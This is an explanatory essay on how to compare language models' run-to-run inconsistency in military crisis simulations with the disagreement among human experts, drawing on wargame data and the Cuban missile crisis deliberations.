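# Language-model inconsistency and human variability in crisis decisions

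## What counts as inconsistency, and what should be compared with what?

In research on artificial intelligence and military decisions, a language model is inconsistent when it gives different answers about the same crisis. People are also inconsistent: two experts who read the same briefing often recommend different things, and a single expert can recommend one thing in March and another in May. We can only determine whether models vary more than people after specifying which kind of human variation to compare with which kind of variation in the model's output.

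Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) report in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* that the US Army and Marine Corps have adopted language models to help with battle planning. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that models may still shape the assessments and options those humans see.

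### A crisis game and a model that plays it

A crisis wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions in a scripted conflict. They read a briefing and choose or write down a course of action. Often they then receive a second instalment that calls for another decision. Shrivastava and colleagues gave five language models such a game about the Taiwan Strait. Tension between the United States and China is rising, and the model has to recommend a course of action to the American president. In the second instalment, an American ship misfires and causes Chinese casualties. In one version, China denounces the incident and calls for calm; in the other, it declares that it wants greater control over the disputed territory.

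A language model writes its recommendation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) explains that a neural network assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, and a sampling procedure then draws one using those probabilities. The token is added to the text, and the process repeats with new probabilities until the answer is complete. An early draw can affect everything after it. If the first verb happens to be "withdraw", the rest of the paragraph will probably support withdrawal. Over many runs of the same prompt, the share of each answer approaches the probability that the network and the sampling procedure together give it.

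A run is one complete answer, or one complete game, that a model produces from a given prompt with no memory of earlier runs.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model draws each token. The usual formula raises each probability p to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the whole answer depends on one token, and the model gives "reinforce" a probability of 0.2 and "hold" 0.8. At T = 1 these probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the chance of "reinforce" falls to about 6%, and at T = 2 it rises to 33%. At T = 0 the model always takes the most likely token, at least in principle. Shrivastava and colleagues left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their zero-temperature tests because Anthropic's documentation does not guarantee identical outputs at that setting.

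Raising the temperature has little effect when the model already gives one answer almost all the probability. If "reinforce" starts at 0.1%, doubling the temperature raises it only to about 3%. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, observed this when Llama 3.3 rated people's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". At temperature 1 it gave every "only" sentence the top rating in all 20 runs, and on a subset of sentences its answers stayed highly stable up to temperature 2. This result comes from one model on a language task, but temperature changes probabilities in the same way for other models and tasks.

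### Four kinds of variation

Take the misfire in the strait and reduce the decision to a yes-or-no question: should the president send more warships?

Repeat variation is the difference between answers when the same person, team or model judges the same case more than once. An analyst might answer no after reading a file and yes after rereading it a month later, and a model's answer might change from one run to the next. Psychologists call consistency across such repeats test–retest reliability, and the medical review *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* uses the term intra-rater reliability.

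If two analysts read the same file and disagree, the difference is between-person variation (inter-rater reliability, in medical terms). Between-person variation also includes differences between teams.

The counterpart among machines is between-model variation, where one company's model tends to say no and another's tends to say yes. A single run from each cannot show these tendencies, because the two answers might differ only by chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), an audit of language models that grade other models' work, had this problem when comparing successive versions of the same grader. Its original statistics came from one call per version, so they mixed the effect of the version change with sampling noise. The remedy was to call the same version repeatedly and use the variation in its answers as a baseline. Updates also blur the line between the first kind of variation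 and this one. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that providers can change a model without notice. A researcher who repeats a question after six months may therefore be questioning a different model under the same name.

Finally, the answer can change when one briefing says that the ship "misfired" and another says that it "fired by accident". This is wording variation, a difference in answers caused by rewording the question without changing its meaning. There are two ways to isolate it. Shrivastava and colleagues wrote two alternatives to each bullet point of their briefing, randomly assembled 20 equivalent versions, and took one answer to each at temperature 0, so that sampling could contribute almost nothing. The testing tool *MAWILE* (2026) instead runs the original wording many times first, then checks whether rewording changes the answer more than repetition does.

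Some edits to a prompt change the situation as well as the wording. Jensen and colleagues varied which country the decision-maker represented, and in some versions added a sentence saying that the state's survival was at risk. A good adviser might well give different advice after either change. Answer order is harder to classify. The options were shuffled on every run, which stops a model's preference for, say, the first option from distorting the totals, but also means that two runs can differ in option order as well as in the model's random sampling. The effect of order looks small in the escalation scenarios, where models picked each of the five positions between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if they had no preference.

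### Bias, noise and the kinds of noise

The best-known framework for human inconsistency comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Bias, in their sense, is the average error. Noise is the scatter of the errors around that average. The two add up in squares:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

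Suppose four advisers rate how forceful the reply to the misfire should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose the right answer is 4. They say 3, 5, 7 and 9. Their average is 6, so the bias is 2 and its square is 4. The answers lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from their average, so noise² is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The errors against the right answer are −1, 1, 3 and 5, and their mean square is 9, which equals the squared bias plus noise².

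In a real crisis, nobody knows the correct answer. Bias can then be measured only against a reference answer that people agree to use, but noise can be measured without one. As Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an organisation can run a "noise audit" by giving the same realistic case to several employees with interchangeable jobs and seeing how much their judgments differ. He also defined noise as *unwanted* variability, so calling variability noise requires a judgment about whether it is wanted. An insurer wants its underwriters to quote the same price, but a president who convenes advisers with different expertise may want them to differ.

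Noise itself has parts. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a commentary on the book for cancer doctors, give the formula:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) explains level noise using a table with one row per judge and one column per case. The average of a row is that judge's level, and level noise is the standard deviation of those averages. Among crisis advisers, it is the difference between those who are usually hawkish and those who are usually dovish. Pattern noise is the variation that remains after accounting for these levels. For example, an adviser of average hawkishness might be unusually harsh about incidents at sea and unusually mild about cyberattacks. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from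 passing circumstances such as fatigue or time pressure. Separating it from an adviser's lasting quirks requires giving the same adviser the same case at least twice.

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, introduces bias and noise with five friends who share a rifle and fire one shot each. The example illustrates both well, but with one shot per person, nobody can tell how much of the scatter comes from differences between the friends and how much from each friend's unsteady hand. Kahneman told Nesterak that he and his co-authors were most interested in the differences between people. The emphasis has to shift for language models. An office that sends every question to one model, with fixed wording and settings, has only one adviser, so it has no level noise and no lasting disagreements between advisers. All its noise is occasion noise, though its bias may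 still be large.

### The same adviser again, or a new one?

Suppose a model's answer on the warships is no in one run and yes in the next. If we treat the two runs as one adviser who changed position when asked again, the human benchmark should have the same people judge the same case twice. If we treat them as two advisers from a large pool who disagree, it should have many people each judge the case once.

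The choice matters because the two human quantities can be wildly different. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, write the variation in a human population as a sum, using a standard identity that statisticians call the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within a person + variance between people's averages

Two hypothetical staffs each have a hundred analysts. On the first, every analyst has a 0.2 probability of saying yes to the warships on any given day. On the second, twenty analysts always say yes and eighty always say no. If we poll either staff once, about 20% will say yes, and the total variance is 0.16 in both cases. If we poll them again, about a third of the analysts on the first staff will change their answer, while nobody on the second will. A single survey therefore can't distinguish the two staffs, and a hundred runs of a model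 with 20% yes answers would look the same as both.

A model's runs can arguably be read as a pool of advisers, because models learn from text by a vast number of people and their probabilities might mirror how opinion divides. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) documents that researchers sometimes treat these probabilities as a model's confidence in an answer and sometimes as the spread of human views. A method called silicon sampling goes further and uses model calls as stand-ins for survey respondents, each playing a persona (a character or background described in the prompt).

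The mechanism favours the first reading, though, because every run comes from one network with one training history. Brousse and Radpour conclude that the scatter across runs is noise around a single fixed judgment, while the scatter across people reflects real differences in interpretation. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested silicon sampling on a public-opinion benchmark and found that the same persona gave the same answer every time on more than half of the questions. Kenny and colleagues point out that repeated sampling measures how much a model's output varies, but does not establish that the model has reproduced the differences between people. Anyone using runs as a pool of people therefore has to show that the spread matches a human one.

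The analogy with one person asked twice is also imperfect, because a person may remember the first answer and stick to it, which a fresh run cannot do. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that models are neither individual participants nor populations, and that statistics designed for either do not carry over automatically. The most common mistake is to count runs as people. Lin calls this pseudoreplication, which means treating dependent observations as independent. If 20% of a thousand runs answer yes, they establish that model's rate for that prompt to within about 2.5 percentage points, but they do not show how a thousand officers, or even the next model, would vote.

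| What varies on the model side | Matching human benchmark | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one model on one prompt, read as the same adviser asked again | The same people or teams judging one case twice | Whether the model is steadier than a person |
| Many runs of one model, read as a pool of advisers | Many people or teams judging the case once each | Whether the runs cover the range of human choices |
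| Several models, each with repeated runs | Several people or teams, ideally with repeated judgments | Whether the choice of adviser matters as much among models as among people |
| One model on equivalent wordings | The same people on equivalent wordings | Whether phrasing moves models more than people |

Even if a model's answers across many runs matched the range of human opinion perfectly, someone who asked it once would see only one answer. *Express Your Doubts* (2025), a paper on how models should convey uncertainty, objects that a model that samples from a range of positions states one of them with full confidence and leaves out the rest.

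### Measures of disagreement

Researchers report inconsistency in several units, and the figures do not convert by eye.

Pairwise disagreement is the probability that two randomly chosen answers to the same case differ. If an action is recommended with probability p, two answers differ when the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse, so the probability is 2p(1 − p). With more than two options, it is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a finite set of runs, it is the share of pairs that differ. Jensen and colleagues show a scenario in which Llama 4 Maverick recommended threatening conventional force in four of five runs and using it in the other. Four of the ten possible pairs differ, so the observed disagreement is 0.4.

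Unanimity over k runs is the probability that all k answers agree. For a yes-or-no action it is pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability of a yes on a single run. The formula assumes that p stays fixed and that the runs are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also assumes independent runs when it estimates how often a model gives an unsafe answer.

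Suppose the model recommends warships with probability 0.2. Two answers then disagree with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so they agree 68% of the time. Five runs all agree with probability 0.2⁵ + 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Over ten runs, unanimity drops to 11%, even though the model has not changed. If one study reports that pairs of experts agree 60% of the time and another that five runs of a model agree on 40% of prompts, we can't tell which is more consistent until both results are expressed in the same measure.

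Averages across many prompts also hide how inconsistency is distributed among them. A benchmark yields 33% unanimity over five runs if every prompt has p = 0.2, but also if the model is completely certain about 28% of the prompts and chooses between two answers with equal probability on the rest. These two models would be very different to use as advisers, because the second is fully consistent on some questions.

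Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance. Its formula is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

where the observed part compares answers to the same case and the expected part compares answers paired at random from the whole data set. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The measure came from studies in which several human raters code the same material. Jensen and colleagues apply it by treating each of a model's five runs as a rater, so a statistic built for agreement between people measures repeat variation. It also accepts graded distances, which lets them count a split between no escalation and a nuclear threat as worse than a split between two conventional options.

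Alpha depends on the mix of cases as well as on how consistently the model answers. If the probability of a yes answer is 0.2 on every prompt, disagreement is 0.32 both within prompts and across the whole set, so alpha is 0. If the probability is 0.2 on half the prompts and 0.8 on the other half, disagreement within prompts is still 0.32, but random pairs of answers from the whole set differ half the time, so alpha rises to 0.36. In real data, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an alpha of 0.00 on questions about whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, even though its five runs agreed on 100% of prompts, rounded to the nearest percentage point. Almost every answer was the same option, so chance alone would have produced near-perfect agreement, and a few stray answers determined alpha.

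These three measures suit multiple-choice answers. For written recommendations, Shrivastava and colleagues use a text-similarity score called BERTScore. A language model turns each token of two texts into a vector that reflects its context. The method then pairs every token with its closest match in the other text and combines the similarities into one number. Their inconsistency score is 1 minus that number, averaged over all 190 possible pairs of 20 answers. Identical texts score 0. To calibrate the scale, they altered a set of sample answers on general topics. On average, swapping in synonyms gave a score of 0.08, rearranging the sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the wording as close as possible gave 0.37. They treat scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning.

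The score measures differences between texts, which are not quite the same as differences between decisions. One pair of GPT-4 answers to the Taiwan game scored 0.73, twice the value for a deliberate change of meaning. Both answers called for going to the United Nations and strengthening the defences of the same naval task force, but one withdrew a damaged destroyer while the other authorised flares and sound cannons against Chinese vessels. That is a real disagreement, yet both answers might well fall on the same step of a five-step scale from no escalation to nuclear use. A multiple-choice study could therefore count them as agreeing, even though the text score treats them as severely inconsistent.

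### Why pooled answers look more variable

All of these measures require the answers to be about the same case. Suppose a model always advises against more warships when China calls for calm after the misfire, and always advises in favour when China asserts its claim to the territory. Its pairwise disagreement is 0 within each version. If equal numbers of answers from the two versions are pooled, half are yes and pairwise disagreement is 0.5. That is the maximum for a yes-or-no question, and the same as for a model that answers at random, even though this model responded consistently to the facts.

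This is the law of total variance again, with experimental conditions in place of people. For a yes-or-no action and two conditions of equal size, pooled disagreement equals the average disagreement within conditions plus half the squared difference between their rates. Pooling sometimes adds little disagreement. Across the models Jensen and colleagues tested, nuclear threats or nuclear use made up 10% of escalation answers when the United States was the acting state and 31% when North Korea was. If every prompt followed its country's average, disagreement would be 0.30 within countries and 0.33 when pooled. But the added term grows with the square of the gap, so pooling inflates disagreement far more when conditions reverse an answer than when they shift it slightly. The same problem can affect human data. When some teams in a wargame receive a harsher second instalment than others, part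 of the spread in their choices comes from the difference in scripts. Analysts have to remove that part before comparing the teams with a model that read only one version.

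## How much do expert teams differ when given the same crisis?

Researchers can measure how much expert teams disagree only if many teams face the same crisis under the same rules. Most wargames don't meet this condition, because opponents and referees react differently each time and organisers seldom rerun the same game. The International Crisis Wargame had no opponent or referee, and its designers ran it at universities, military colleges, a nuclear weapons laboratory and online. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the decisions of 580 players in 115 teams.

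### The International Crisis Wargame

Each team of four to six people acts as the cabinet of a fictional country called Our State, with members taking roles such as head of state and minister of defence. Their neighbour, Other State, has equal military strength and also has nuclear weapons. In scenario 1, Other State stirs up an uprising in the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, then declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In scenario 2, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

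After each briefing, the team fills in a response plan. It describes its strategy in its own words, ranks its objectives and ticks any of sixteen preset actions, which range from diplomacy and economic incentives to nuclear attack. Nobody plays Other State or rules on whether a plan works, so differences between plans cannot come from an opponent's moves or a referee's decisions. The organisers told players that scenario 2 did not depend on what they had done in scenario 1, so every team faced the same second crisis.

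The organisers deliberately varied one thing: they randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions concerning nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders order a launch. In the first condition, teams had a cyber weapon that could probably cut off Other State's ability to launch (an "exploit"). In the second, they learned that Other State had such a weapon against them (a "vulnerability"). Teams in the third condition had both, and teams in the fourth had neither.

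*Hacking Nuclear Stability* gives a total of 115 teams, but its list of sites adds up to 117. Twenty of these teams played only scenario 1, so the results for scenario 2 must come from about 95 teams.

### How far the teams spread

The table shows the share of teams that chose each action, as Schneider and colleagues report it, and the pairwise disagreement calculated from that share, which can be at most 0.5.

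| Scenario | Action | Share of teams | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyberattack on military targets | 40% | 0.48 |
| 1 | Nuclear alert | 33% | 0.44 |
| 1 | Cyberattack on civilian targets | 30% | 0.42 |
| 1 | Nuclear attack | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | Counter-invasion | 37% | 0.47 |
| 2 | Attack at sea | 78% | 0.34 |
| 2 | Nuclear alert | 81% | 0.31 |
| 2 | Air attack | 85% | 0.26 |
| 2 | Special forces operations | 88% | 0.21 |
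| 2 | Nuclear attack | 9% | 0.16 |

In the milder crisis, teams were nearly as divided as they could be over whether to put nuclear forces on alert. When the crisis got worse, most took the same side and disagreement fell to 0.31, but they then split over whether to send troops into Other State. Teams agreed unanimously on nuclear use in scenario 1 and mostly agreed in scenario 2, where the 9% in the minority amounts to eight or nine teams.

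Whole plans differed more than any single row shows. Even if the choices are related, adding the disagreement figures for several actions gives the average number of those actions on which two randomly chosen teams differ. For the six actions listed under scenario 2, the total is about 1.75, so two teams that read the same briefing would typically have disagreed on one or two major military steps.

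The teams agreed much more about what they wanted. Almost a quarter of the scenario 1 plans contained the exact words "status quo", and only three teams suggested using the crisis to improve on it. The written plans for scenario 2 diverged again on strategy. A little under half of the teams (43) explicitly described a campaign to destroy or disable Other State's nuclear forces, and pairwise disagreement on that point is about 0.49.

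### What the cyber conditions explain

Part of this spread could come from differences between the four conditions, since teams with different cyber capabilities had different reasons to act. Schneider and colleagues give the rates for each condition, so we can calculate how much teams with the same information disagreed.

| Condition | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Disagreement within condition | Nuclear use, scenario 2 | Disagreement within condition |
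|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 0.48 | 21% | 0.33 |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 0.47 | 11% | 0.20 |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0.40 | 0% | 0 |
| Neither | 28% | 0.40 | 0% | 0 |

The conditions explain almost none of the disagreement about nuclear alert. If the four groups were equal in size, disagreement within conditions would average 0.44, and pooling the groups would raise it by less than 0.01.

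For nuclear use, by contrast, the same calculation gives an average of 0.13 within conditions and 0.15 after pooling, so the conditions account for only about a tenth of the total. But teams without the exploit were unanimous, while two randomly chosen teams with the exploit and no vulnerability would have disagreed a third of the time. The briefing therefore affected how much teams disagreed as well as how many escalated. The samples are small, with about 24 teams per condition, so 21% is five teams, and a group with no observed nuclear use could still have a true rate as high as 12%.

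Teams with identical information could differ widely on whether to use the exploit. In scenario 1, 45% of the teams that had the exploit and no vulnerability used it, so pairwise disagreement was about 0.50. In scenario 2, 82% used it, and disagreement fell to about 0.30.

Some of the remaining variation came from how teams read the briefing. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included an attack on Other State's nuclear command in their scenario 2 plan, even though, according to their handout, they had no access to it. In a survey, 59% of players said they had thought of a particular country during the game, and their answers included India and Pakistan, Crimea, North Korea and Venezuela. A team thinking of Crimea may well judge the risks differently from one thinking of India and Pakistan.

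Teams also reacted to the vulnerability in opposite ways. Many players said it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, because they doubted that their own would work. Other teams gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch, or planned to automate retaliation. One team authorised its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a successful cyberattack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State that it had done so. The form had no box for delegation or automation, so the percentages for the sixteen actions omit these decisions, which were some of the most dangerous differences between teams.

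These figures all describe teams, and a team's plan can hide disagreement among its members. One player who pushed for nuclear use reported being overruled and "impeached" as head of the executive. Individuals asked separately might have disagreed more than the cabinets did, though discussion can also push a group towards an extreme. The answer of a model working alone may not be comparable to the plan of a cabinet that has argued for an hour.

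### Other games with human players

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a smaller game in 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The game, described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, involved a fictional dispute in which a nuclear-armed rival threatened the players' ally. The organisers randomly divided the players between two rooms. Only the players in one room knew how far the rival had built artificial intelligence into its military and intelligence systems. Neither group knew that the rival's moves were scripted.

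In the first of three rounds, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, which the organisers had graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). In the room where players knew the rival's capabilities, 10 responses were at level 1 and 14 (36%) were at level 3, which implies a total of 39. Even if all the others had been at one level, two responses drawn at random would have differed in severity about two-thirds of the time. In the other room, 60% of responses were at level 3, and two responses drawn at random would still have differed more than half the time.

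These experienced players did not converge on one level of pressure. But the figures count each response separately, so a single player who combined a mild diplomatic step with a stronger economic one adds to the apparent disagreement. The players in each room also talked to one another, so their choices were not independent. Average severity did not differ significantly between the rooms in that round. It did in the third round, after heavy conventional strikes, when the room that lacked information about the rival's systems chose more aggressive conventional attacks.

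*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed a much larger set of games and found far more nuclear use. It covered 425 games of SIGNAL, an online strategy game in which three players, two of them with nuclear weapons, compete for resources, infrastructure and territory over five rounds. In 216 games, the researchers added low-yield and electromagnetic pulse weapons to the usual high-yield ones to test whether smaller weapons make nuclear use more likely. The added weapons had no detectable effect. The regression coefficients imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73% of games under either arsenal, which gives a pairwise disagreement of 0.40.

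Players knew which round was the last, so they could attack in that round without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum excluded it, the implied rate for games with only high-yield weapons fell to 61%. Pairwise disagreement then rises to 0.48, because 61% is closer to an even split. A group that escalates less can therefore look less consistent, so a comparison between people and models has to report both the rate and the disagreement.

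The gap between 73% in SIGNAL and 9% in the International Crisis Wargame is weak evidence of how much people differ within one crisis. The SIGNAL players came from a convenience sample, a university laboratory and Amazon's online marketplace for paid tasks, and they played for points against live opponents. One unexpected move could make two SIGNAL games diverge, whereas every cabinet in the International Crisis Wargame faced the same script.

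In the 1950s, game designers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force, had already seen how strongly a game's rules affect its result. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, used RAND's archives to reconstruct two rival "Cold War Games". The mathematicians' game reduced the world to quantities such as crop yields and military forces, and fixed the effects of a hydrogen bomb in a table of percentage losses. It escalated to nuclear war several times. Once, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a player representing the Middle East then occupied them both.

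RAND's social scientists thought this absurd and designed their own game. Regional specialists played governments, referees could reject implausible moves, and a separate committee introduced events such as famines and the deaths of leaders. They played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956, and nobody used a nuclear weapon. The last round took a month and had three State Department officers among the players.

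Emery attributes the contrast to realism, which made the social scientists' players feel responsible for the consequences. That is plausible, and one participant recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to choose. But the two games also differed in their players, rules and secrecy, and the first two of the social scientists' four rounds were largely tests of the design. Emery also acknowledges uncertainty about why the mathematicians were ready to use nuclear weapons. The comparison is good evidence that a game's design can reverse its outcome, but it doesn't show which feature did so.

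The social scientists' format spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and to government, where senior officials and officers played it. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examined the records of 26 such games from 1958 to 1972. According to Emery's account, players used nuclear weapons in two of them. The usual formula gives a pairwise disagreement of 0.14, close to the 0.16 in scenario 2 of the International Crisis Wargame.

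The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the 26 games covered many different crises. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, points out that one game concerned a crisis in Poland. If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary or Czechoslovakia, in which NATO did not intervene, he notes, nuclear restraint would be unsurprising. A few easy cases like that would make the players look more united than they would be in a hard one.

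Pauly's records are more useful for showing why players agreed on a choice. Players cited fear of retaliation in twelve games, the lack of any military need for nuclear weapons in nine and damage to reputation in eight. They raised ethical arguments in three and concern about setting a precedent in one. Ludvik considers roughly a quarter of the coding decisions debatable, so the exact counts are uncertain. Still, the groups that held back did not all do so for the same reason, and a tally of their actions alone would show complete agreement.

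### Do games show how people would really decide?

Players know that nobody will die, and Ludvik, while praising Pauly's use of the records, cautions that decision makers might behave differently when the consequences are unreal. Schneider and colleagues reply that hours of discussion over a detailed scenario draw people in more than a survey does. In an online session of their game, 97.5% of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of people who received the same material as a survey. At MIT, 64.9% of 77 participants described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense". During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that the crisis showed how realistic his recent games had been.

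This is decent evidence that players pay attention and care, but not that they choose as they would with lives at risk. Only records of actual crises can test that. In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), Reddie offers another defence, that players with something to win are more likely to reveal how they would respond than survey respondents with nothing at stake. But wanting to win points is a poor substitute for fearing war. SIGNAL gave players explicit conditions for winning, and most of its games went nuclear.

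The format affects what people recommend. Reddie and Goldblum also put similar situations to 208 people in a survey. Adding the smaller nuclear weapons raised the share who recommended nuclear use from about 33% to more than 60%, though it had made almost no difference in the game. If people respond so differently to a written vignette and a game, a model that has read a one-page prompt should not be treated as having done the same task as a team that has played for three hours.

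Games may also push players towards action. The organisers want something to happen, so the scripted rival keeps escalating, and ticking "air attack" on a form has no real consequences. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why scenarios include nuclear use when none has occurred in practice since 1945, and points to the political obstacles that scenarios leave out. The sixteen boxes on the form do not cover cabinet resignations, hostile legislatures or frightened allies.

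Wargame designers have partly addressed the risk that a game's design shapes its results. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) recommends giving players a range of options so that the design does not favour the result the researchers expect. SIGNAL therefore rewards economic growth as well as security. Schneider and colleagues worried that a game with a single move per crisis would provoke dramatic one-off actions. They were reassured when many teams wrote conditional plans ("if Other State does this, then we would do that") and players said they were saving their cyber weapon for later.

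The absence of nuclear attacks in scenario 1 also suggests that any pull towards action has limits. That pull could still be strong for less drastic steps, and it would distort disagreement as well as the average. For example, if only 10% of real cabinets would counter-invade in scenario 2, pairwise disagreement would be 0.18, compared with 0.47 in the game.

It is also unclear how many players in the International Crisis Wargame should count as experts. While 56% described themselves as senior professionals with at least fifteen years' experience, 18% were students or at entry level, and only 16% claimed nuclear expertise. The players in Norway and Argentina were mostly naval officers, while those at MIT and Tufts included business students. Some of the disagreement between teams may therefore reflect differences in profession or experience. Schneider and colleagues leave that analysis to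 future work.

Other games give conflicting evidence on how much players' expertise matters. Ludvik notes that the senior players in Pauly's games were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences between games with more and fewer players who had relevant education, knowledge or experience. Few of their players were real policymakers, so this result is weaker evidence about governments than about whether a security background changes play in an online game. The CSIS players all had long experience and still spread across the scale, so novices probably don't account for all the disagreement in other games.

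The last objection is that games are rarely repeated exactly. Letchford and colleagues observe that traditional games almost never recur with the same scenario and starting conditions, and that referees introduce further differences. The RAND mathematician Robert Specht recognised in the 1950s that games realistic enough to satisfy specialists are hard to replicate, and that simplifying them enough to replicate makes them less realistic. The International Crisis Wargame is less realistic because it uses fictional countries and a silent opponent, but its teams can be compared. Its design and data are public, and the Hoover Institution provides the materials to anyone who wants to run it again.

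Even so, it tested many teams on only two related crises, so it cannot show whether the hawkish teams would also be hawkish in a different kind of dispute. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, covering all the relevant variables would take experiments too large for even a well-funded game with human players.

No team in the International Crisis Wargame played the same scenario twice, so the wargame's figure of 0.44 for nuclear alert combines lasting differences between teams with any differences the same team would have shown on another day.

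## How differently have leaders and advisers judged the same real crisis?

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-recorded case of advisers judging the same crisis, because President John F. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings. American spy planes had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and on 16 October Kennedy called in the advisers who became known as the ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council). They saw the same photographs and heard the same briefings, but over the next five days they disagreed about what to do, and several changed their minds.

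### The first day

Secretary of State Dean Rusk opened the morning meeting with two alternatives and didn't choose between them, according to the abridged transcript in JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*. The United States could destroy the missiles in a sudden air strike, or it could warn its allies and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and build up pressure. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon preferred a quick strike because he thought a public warning would push the Soviets into promising to retaliate. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also wanted to attack without warning, and then to blockade Cuba to keep more missiles from arriving. Vice President Lyndon Johnson would "take it out" if the commanders agreed. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, saw a political advantage in hitting only the missiles.

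Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, raised the option of invasion, pointing out that bombing would kill many people and that the Soviets could simply send more missiles. History News Network's *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis* therefore presents him as an advocate of more force, though his remarks can sound like an argument for restraint. He also passed his brother a note: "I now know how Tojo felt when he was planning Pearl Harbor." Many have read it as a joke at the hawks' expense, a reading that American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) contrasts with what he said aloud the same day.

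By the end of the morning the president had apparently decided at least to strike the missiles. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said, referring to that strike. He left open only whether to bomb airfields as well and whether to invade. The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* reports the same certainty about the strike.

That evening, in the meeting transcribed by Naftali and Zelikow in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara described a blockade as a course between diplomacy and bombing. The United States would watch Cuba continuously, stop further offensive weapons at sea, and threaten to attack the Soviet Union if anyone used the missiles. He admitted that this plan had major defects, but he doubted that the missiles were a military problem at all. The Chiefs had told him that the missiles changed the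 strategic balance "substantially", while he thought they changed it "not at all".

The Chiefs would also rather have done nothing than strike the missiles alone. Taylor nevertheless argued against invasion. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16*, he thought it would tie up 250,000 troops and play Khrushchev's game. Robert Kennedy asked whether the country should "get it over with, and take our losses", and whether it could find or create an incident as a pretext. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had already told the president not to attack until he had explored a peaceful solution.

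Some of these disputes concerned facts that nobody could check in time. McNamara expected a large air strike to set off a Cuban uprising that would force the United States to invade, while the State Department's Alexis Johnson expected Cubans to stay at home. Experts on the Soviet Union disagreed about whether Khrushchev thought he was taking a big risk.

### Who changed position, and why

The table gives the positions of the president and eight advisers, as the tapes and written records show them.

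| Official | 16 October | 19 October | 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy | Strike the missiles at least | Leaning towards blockade | Blockade, with a strike in preparation |
| McGeorge Bundy | Strike the missiles only | Air strike | Air strike |
| Maxwell Taylor | Broad air strike, no invasion yet | Air strike | Broad air strike |
| Douglas Dillon | Air strike | Air strike | Air strike, perhaps 72 hours after a blockade |
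| John McCone (CIA director) | Absent | Air strike | Blockade with a 72-hour ultimatum |
| Robert McNamara | Raised blockade as an option | Blockade | Blockade, then negotiation |
| Robert Kennedy | Pressed the case for invasion | Blockade first | Blockade, then a strike if work continued |
| Dean Rusk | Undecided | Leaning towards blockade | Blockade |
| Adlai Stevenson | Diplomacy before any strike | Blockade | Blockade and a negotiated trade |

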